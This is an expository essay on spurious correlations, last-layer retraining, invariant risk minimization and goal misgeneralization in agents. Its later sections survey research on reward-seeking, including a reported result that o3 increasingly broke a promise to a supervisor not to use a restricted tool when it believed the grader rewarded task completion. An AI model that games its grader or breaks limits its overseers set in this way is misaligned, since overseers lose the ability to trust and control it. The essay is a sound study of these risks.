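A network can contain the invariant feature even when its predictions don't use it. Kirichenko and colleagues built images whose top half was a handwritten 0 or 1 and whose bottom half was a harder image, such as a coat or a dress. In the training data, both halves always agreed with the label. The trained network relied entirely on the easy digit and scored 0% on the worst group, where the halves disagreed. But a linear classifier trained on the network's features with balanced data classified the bottom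 half with high accuracy.

This failed in the hardest version, where the bottom half showed a car or a truck and the digit still matched the label perfectly. When the digit matched the label only 99% or 95% of the time, the linear classifier succeeded in this version too. Even rare counterexamples can therefore make a large difference to the features, although they may not be enough to correct the predictions.

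In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues traced most of group DRO's advantage to the last layer. In their Waterbirds experiment, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After they retrained each network's last layer on balanced data, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90.0% for group DRO. Across six datasets, including chest X-rays and satellite images, no robustness method they tried beat ERM by more than 1 to 2 points after retraining. Architecture and pretraining had a large effect on the features. They also mention a related observation from domain generalization, most likely the frozen-feature experiment.

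The text results in both papers come from BERT, an early and small language model. The least favorable case was MultiNLI, where retraining gained about 9 points but stayed 3 points below group DRO. Grunenwald and colleagues got large gains from IRM on a frozen language model, which also fits feature sufficiency, because those gains were possible only if the model's output contained the information the classifier needed. All of these experiments test classification, not models that write text or take actions.

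### When the features are not sufficient

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, give a theory of when last-layer retraining should fail. In their model, the label is a linear function of the invariant features plus noise of variance $\eta_c^2$. In the training data, the environmental features are a copy of the label plus noise of variance $\eta_e^2$. In the test data, they are only noise. ERM minimizes the training error by giving the invariant features the share

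$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_e^2}{\eta_c^2+\eta_e^2}$$

of the weight and the environmental features the rest. If the environmental noise has three times the standard deviation of the label noise, $\alpha$ is 0.9. If it has a third, $\alpha$ is 0.1.

The trained features then mix the two signals, and a new last layer can rescale the mixture but not fully separate it. When the invariant signal is a small share of the mixture, scaling it up also amplifies the noise from the environmental features. For a two-layer linear network, Ye and colleagues prove that the error after retraining approaches a value at most $1+\eta_c^2/\eta_e^2$ times the minimum if $\eta_c<\eta_e$. If $\eta_c>\eta_e$, the error can be many times the minimum.

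They tested the theory by flipping some of the labels. On Waterbirds, where the background doesn't match the bird in 5% of the training images, they compared the features before and after ERM fine-tuning, retraining the last layer each time. With correct labels, fine-tuning improved worst-group accuracy by 1.81 points. With 10% of the labels flipped, it lowered worst-group accuracy by 5.5 points. On combined images like those of Kirichenko and colleagues, the effect ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12. Noisy labels made the features worse but not useless, as worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 87.6% with 10% of the labels flipped.

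The gain of only 1.81 points with correct labels indicates that the pretrained network already had most of the features it needed for Waterbirds, so success there is weak evidence that ERM produces them. The control in the frozen-feature experiment is better evidence, because the pretrained features did poorly.

Ye and colleagues also ran nearly the same experiment, training networks on three DomainBed datasets and then retraining the last layer on the hidden domain. ERM's features reached 91.7% accuracy on PACS, 76.6% on Office-Home and 83.3% on VLCS, while IRM's reached only 72.4%, 48.3% and 64.4%. Rosenfeld and colleagues had suggested that IRM might learn worse features when it trains a whole network, and these results support that suggestion, at least with default settings. But ERM's features could still be improved. Ye and colleagues' own method, which freezes some pretrained features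 and trains the rest, scored 2 to 3 points higher than ERM on each dataset.

Retraining the last layer can also raise accuracy on one group of images while lowering it on another. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) trained a network to recognize malignant skin lesions. Colored patches appear on the skin in 46% of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.38% to 85.84%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.29% to 77.72%. Part of this trade-off may come from a change in class balance, because the training data had over seven benign images for every malignant one and the retraining data had equal numbers.

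Le and colleagues also looked at heatmaps of individual features. Some features responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch, but others responded to the patch when it was present and to the lesion when it wasn't. Retraining kept some of these mixed features, so the classifier could still depend on the patch. Le and colleagues acknowledge that such heatmaps may be inaccurate, so the evidence is only suggestive. Their paper and that of Ye and colleagues respond to Kirichenko and colleagues, and neither cites the DARE paper.

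Kirichenko and colleagues also found that retraining only the last layer has limits. When an object's shape and texture conflict, a standard ImageNet network follows the shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with the original textures removed raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) challenge the assumption that the features just before the final classifier contain enough information for new distributions, citing the DARE paper as one source of it. They froze trained networks and fitted linear classifiers to the last layer's features and to those of earlier layers. With plenty of labeled data from the new distribution, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the last layer by 16.8 points on Colored MNIST and by 1.6 to 6.3 points on three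 other datasets. For vision transformers, the difference ranged from −0.2 to 1.3 points. These figures slightly favor the earlier layers, because Uselis and Oh chose the best one using the test data.

The gap was larger when they fitted the classifiers only to the original training data. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 56.0% with features from the last layer and 82.0% with features from the best earlier layer, though they still needed data from the new distribution to choose that layer. On Waterbirds, with all the balanced data available for retraining, the two approaches scored almost the same, 92.9% and 93.0%. These results count against relying on the last layer alone, but they support the broader idea that ordinary training leaves useful information somewhere in the network.

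### How small groups of examples shape training

A later paper, *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023), helps explain why a network might learn a misleading feature so strongly. Rosenfeld and Risteski trained a ResNet-18 on small photographs and tracked its loss on every training image. They found pairs of small groups that share a prominent feature but pull the network in opposite directions, such as planes against a blue sky and other objects against a blue sky. Early in training, the network can detect sky but can't yet distinguish birds from planes, so using the sky is the fastest way to reduce the loss. Training may therefore amplify this feature even though it is not the right one. As the network becomes more sensitive to sky, one step makes "plane" more likely for every image with sky and the next makes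 it less likely. The losses on the two groups swing in opposite directions by growing amounts until the overall loss spikes. The network then either relies less on sky or jumps to a different region of solutions. Rosenfeld and Risteski saw similar patterns in other image networks and in transformers trained on text. They studied how training proceeds, not how networks perform on new distributions, so the link to feature sufficiency is an inference, namely that a few counterexamples can strongly affect what a network learns even when they barely change its average loss.

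## What do the results say about goal misgeneralization?

Risteski's papers on distribution shift are about predictors, while goal misgeneralization is usually discussed for systems that act. A video-game experiment connects the two because it has the same structure as the cow-on-the-beach example. In the experiment, an agent received a correct training signal but learned to pursue something that merely accompanied its target.

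### The CoinRun experiment

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions and a numerical reward strengthens the ones that worked. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, worth 10, for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. A program generated 100,000 levels, so the agent had to learn to play the game rather than memorize a route.

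Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still competently reached the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. It missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have, so the coin may have influenced it a little.

The agent had an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, both built on a shared network. Across 950 test images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and having a coin in the image made no discernible difference. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the actor walked through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. A single training run had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin,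 reaching the wall for the critic and moving right for the actor.

Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels largely corrected the problem. The agent went for the coin far more often, and more randomization helped further.

The problem was harder to fix in a second game. A mouse trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

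### Comparison with the theorem on environments

In the terms of the linear IRM theorem, the 100,000 original levels count as one environment. Their layouts differed, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so more levels of this kind could not separate the coin from the end. The levels with random coins acted as a second environment, and there was one misleading feature to rule out. Similarly, in the maze, going to the corner remains a good strategy if the cheese is always near it. In the theorem, too, a new environment helps only if it adds a constraint that the earlier ones didn't impose.

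The comparison with CoinRun is an analogy, not a test of the theorem. The theorem concerns a linear model and the IRM objective, whereas the CoinRun agent maximized its reward and had no information about which levels belonged together. It didn't need that information because running past the coin earned no reward in the altered levels.

The correction was easy because Langosco and colleagues knew which feature to vary. The theorem concerns features nobody has listed, and a designer can't deliberately vary a feature without knowing it exists. With 1,000 such features, IRM needs more than 1,000 suitably different environments in the linear model. Langosco and colleagues expect substitutes for the intended goal to be common in complex tasks and often easier to learn than the goal itself.

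Some substitutes are also harder to spot than a coin's position. In a third game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key worked well. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. Unlike the grass behind a cow, keys do help the agent succeed, but only until it has one for each chest.

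### Two inferences about goals

The theory suggests two inferences that are not in Risteski's papers on distribution shift. One is that a goal can fit every training environment without being the intended one. This extends the linear theorem from predictors to goals, and CoinRun is a direct example.

The other is that a system that misbehaves may still represent the intended goal, so that the fault lies in which features it acts on. This extends the evidence for feature sufficiency, but the CoinRun results don't settle it. The critic's output didn't depend on the coin, but that doesn't show that the shared network failed to detect coins. Kirichenko and colleagues found networks whose predictions didn't use a feature that a new linear layer could recover. Freezing the shared network and fitting a new final layer on levels with randomly placed coins would test whether the same is true here,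 but Langosco and colleagues did not do this.

Both inferences depend on how far the theory's assumptions carry over to systems that act, and several of them don't carry over well.

In the theorems, each training example comes with its correct label, whatever the model predicts. An RL agent gets feedback only on what it tries, so if it always runs right, it learns nothing about a coin on a ledge until it happens to touch one. This strengthens the inference that a wrong goal can survive training, because the agent sees fewer of the comparisons that would reveal it. But the agent may also never have had a reason to learn the right feature, which makes it harder to infer that it has hidden knowledge of that feature.

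Error rates also don't distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as low reward combined with behavior that is better explained by pursuit of some goal than by a mechanical rule. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a path to the wrong square was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path on which the agent got lost. Both paths would count as errors in the IRM theorems. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger settings.

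The theorems also treat the test distribution as outside the model's control, but an agent's actions help determine which situations it meets. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. The closest result in Risteski's work is the online game, in which no algorithm can guarantee shrinking average regret if the adversary extrapolates and reacts to the learner. But an agent's surroundings usually aren't adversarial, so that result is too pessimistic for many cases. DARE's guarantee covers only limited kinds of new variation, and an agent that changes its surroundings may face other kinds.

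An average error rate is a poor measure of safety when one action can do irreparable harm. An agent that takes a million actions and makes a catastrophic choice once in every 100,000 has an error rate of 0.001% but causes ten catastrophes. Even after last-layer retraining, the Waterbirds classifier was wrong about one time in fourteen on its worst group. That error rate may be acceptable for identifying birds, but the result doesn't show that retraining could make an agent's rare decisions safe.

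Retraining also needs labeled examples in which the misleading clue doesn't match the right answer. Such examples are easy to find for birds, but the situation of interest for an AI system may be one that nobody has seen or that is too dangerous to stage. Even if the inference about hidden knowledge is correct, it might then be possible to fix the system only after the failure occurs.

### Does scale remove causal confusion?

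IRM and DARE also require a label for each example saying which environment it came from, and most of the text used to train large models has no such labels. In 2022, alignment researchers debated whether the missing labels matter if the dataset is large and varied enough. Those who thought they do argued that ERM on a fixed dataset leaves models causally confused, meaning that they get cause and effect wrong.

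Their example was a model that predicts whether people buy ice cream from whether they wear shorts, without data on the weather. Suppose that people in shorts buy ice cream 80% of the time when it is sunny and 20% of the time when it isn't. The right prediction for people in shorts is 74% in a place where 90% of shorts-wearing happens in the sun, and 50% in a place where half of it does. A model given only the shorts must make the same prediction in both places, so it will be wrong in at least one of them however much data it has. Adding data from the second place only moves the prediction closer to 50%. The problem goes away if the mixture in the training data matches the place where the model is used, or if the model is given the source of each example, as Zhu and colleagues also showed for classifiers.

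Confusing correlation with causation matters more when the model acts. A model that only predicts ice cream sales can do quite well by looking at clothes, but if a model is used to increase sales, persuading people to wear shorts won't raise them.

Critics replied that a large network can infer hidden variables, such as sunshine from sunscreen, shorts and ice cream appearing together. They added that the training text contains many human explanations of cause and effect. The proponents accepted that a model might form such hypotheses, but doubted that it could tell which were correct without environment labels or data from interventions. They found it plausible, but far from certain, that models would learn to reason robustly about causes from text.

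Another participant cited the last-layer retraining result of Kirichenko and colleagues as evidence that a network may already contain features that aren't confused. The debate did not settle how far this helps. Asked separately about fine-tuning, the proponents said further training by ERM might just teach the model the misleading correlations in the new data. It would then do well on those data and fail again at the next shift.

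The two positions are compatible. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on data balanced so that the known clue no longer predicted the label. Ordinary new data may not be balanced this way, and a last layer retrained on them will use whatever clues they contain. The retraining result therefore counters the claim that ERM fails to learn the right features, but it doesn't show that more ERM will make a model use them.

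The proponents thought that online training, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions, might be a remedy, but they left open whether it would be enough. Developers have since scaled up RL for language models, which gives these models some of the experience that a fixed dataset lacks. It also gives them another goal that they might learn in place of the intended one.

### Pleasing the grader

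In RL, a grader, usually automated, scores the model's outputs. A model may learn to pursue high scores instead of what its developers wanted the grader to measure. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that pursues the developers' goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

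To change what a model believes about its grader, they fine-tune two copies of it on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learns that the grader rewards some behavior while another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. The second copy learns the reverse. The difference in the copies' behavior measures how strongly the model follows the grader when the two authorities disagree.

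Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of one RL run of OpenAI's model o3, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then could not finish its task without the tool.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
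|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended much more on what it believed would earn reward. On coding-style questions, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training when averaged over 14 evaluations, while preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

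The effect found in o3 may not occur in all models trained with RL. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find it. The two results can both be right, since the models and their training differ.

Invariance has more trouble ruling out reward-seeking than reliance on a coin's position. Let $G_e$ be the grader's score in training environment $e$, and $U_e$ the value of the same action by the developers' own standard. The rule "maximize $G_e$" earns the highest possible reward in every environment, by definition. The rule "maximize $U_e$" does so only where both standards favor the same action. Requiring one rule to be optimal in every environment therefore never excludes pleasing the grader, but it does exclude the intended goal if the grader mistakenly favors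 a different action in any of them. An inference from these results and the definition of IRM is that invariance alone can't single out the intended goal.

Adding training environments doesn't help when the substitute goal is the score itself, because no training environment can reward the intended goal while penalizing pursuit of the score. The IRM theorem, by contrast, concerns a shortage of environments, which adding enough suitable ones can fix. In CoinRun, a few altered levels were enough because the reward still followed the coin. Højmark and colleagues likewise conclude that expanding the training distribution is not enough. The grader's approval stops being a reliable guide only when grading is absent or no longer influences the model. Toyota and Fukumizu's main condition rules out this situation, in which something is invariant throughout training but not in all the environments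 that might occur.

More varied training may make goal misgeneralization worse. *Physics of RL* gives a toy model in which reward-seeking reasoning competes with behaviors that earn high reward without reasoning about it. Training reinforces a trick that works in one environment only there, while it can reinforce reasoning about reward in every environment. In the model, enough diversity makes reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start. This result depends on what the system learns in one environment carrying over to the others.

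Most arguments about which traits of a model become more common during RL are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework that describes the training pressures behind such changes quantitatively, which gives researchers a common way to compare and test these arguments.

Whether a trait spreads depends on what a model tends to do before RL, as well as on invariance. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small artificial policy trained with a reward that depended only on the quality of its actions. A second trait that was correlated with quality also became more common, while a negatively correlated trait became rarer. But a trait that none of the available actions displayed could not spread. A model that starts with the intended goal and rarely reasons about graders may therefore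 keep that goal for longer.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that focusing on AIs that care about reward in particular misses similar motivations that are at least as plausible and carry different risks. If several of these motivations fit all the training environments equally well, we can't tell them apart by training performance.

### Can researchers read a goal off a feature?

If behavior in training doesn't reveal an agent's goal, researchers can look inside the network, but inspecting one part in isolation can mislead them about what the whole computes. In *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods* (2023), Kaiyue Wen, Yuchen Li, Bingbin Liu and Risteski studied transformers that learn to process correctly nested brackets, a task simple enough for exact analysis. They proved that very different networks can solve it, and that the attention pattern of a single layer,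 which shows where the network takes its information from, can look almost random in a network that works. The paper isn't about goals, but the same caution applies to the inference about hidden knowledge. Finding a feature that tracks the coin would show that the information is available, not that the agent pursues coins. The paper's results don't rule out methods that examine the whole network or test what happens when a researcher changes a feature.

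### Citations in safety research

Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across diverse environments might reduce goal misgeneralization. They cite the original IRM paper and risk extrapolation, a related method from a paper whose first author was their coauthor David Krueger. They cite nothing by Rosenfeld or Risteski, whose theorems on IRM's failures had appeared two years earlier and bear directly on the suggestion. When the coin was always at the end of the level, IRM would have had no differences between environments to learn from. When the coin was placed randomly in some levels, ordinary training already did much better.

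The blog version of the work on o3, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), opens with the CoinRun agent, which it credits to Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues. It doesn't cite Risteski's papers either. In the 2022 debate, the paper by Kirichenko and colleagues was offered as evidence for feature sufficiency, not the DARE paper. In these cases, safety researchers took up the questions that Risteski and his co-authors worked on, but relied on other people's papers.
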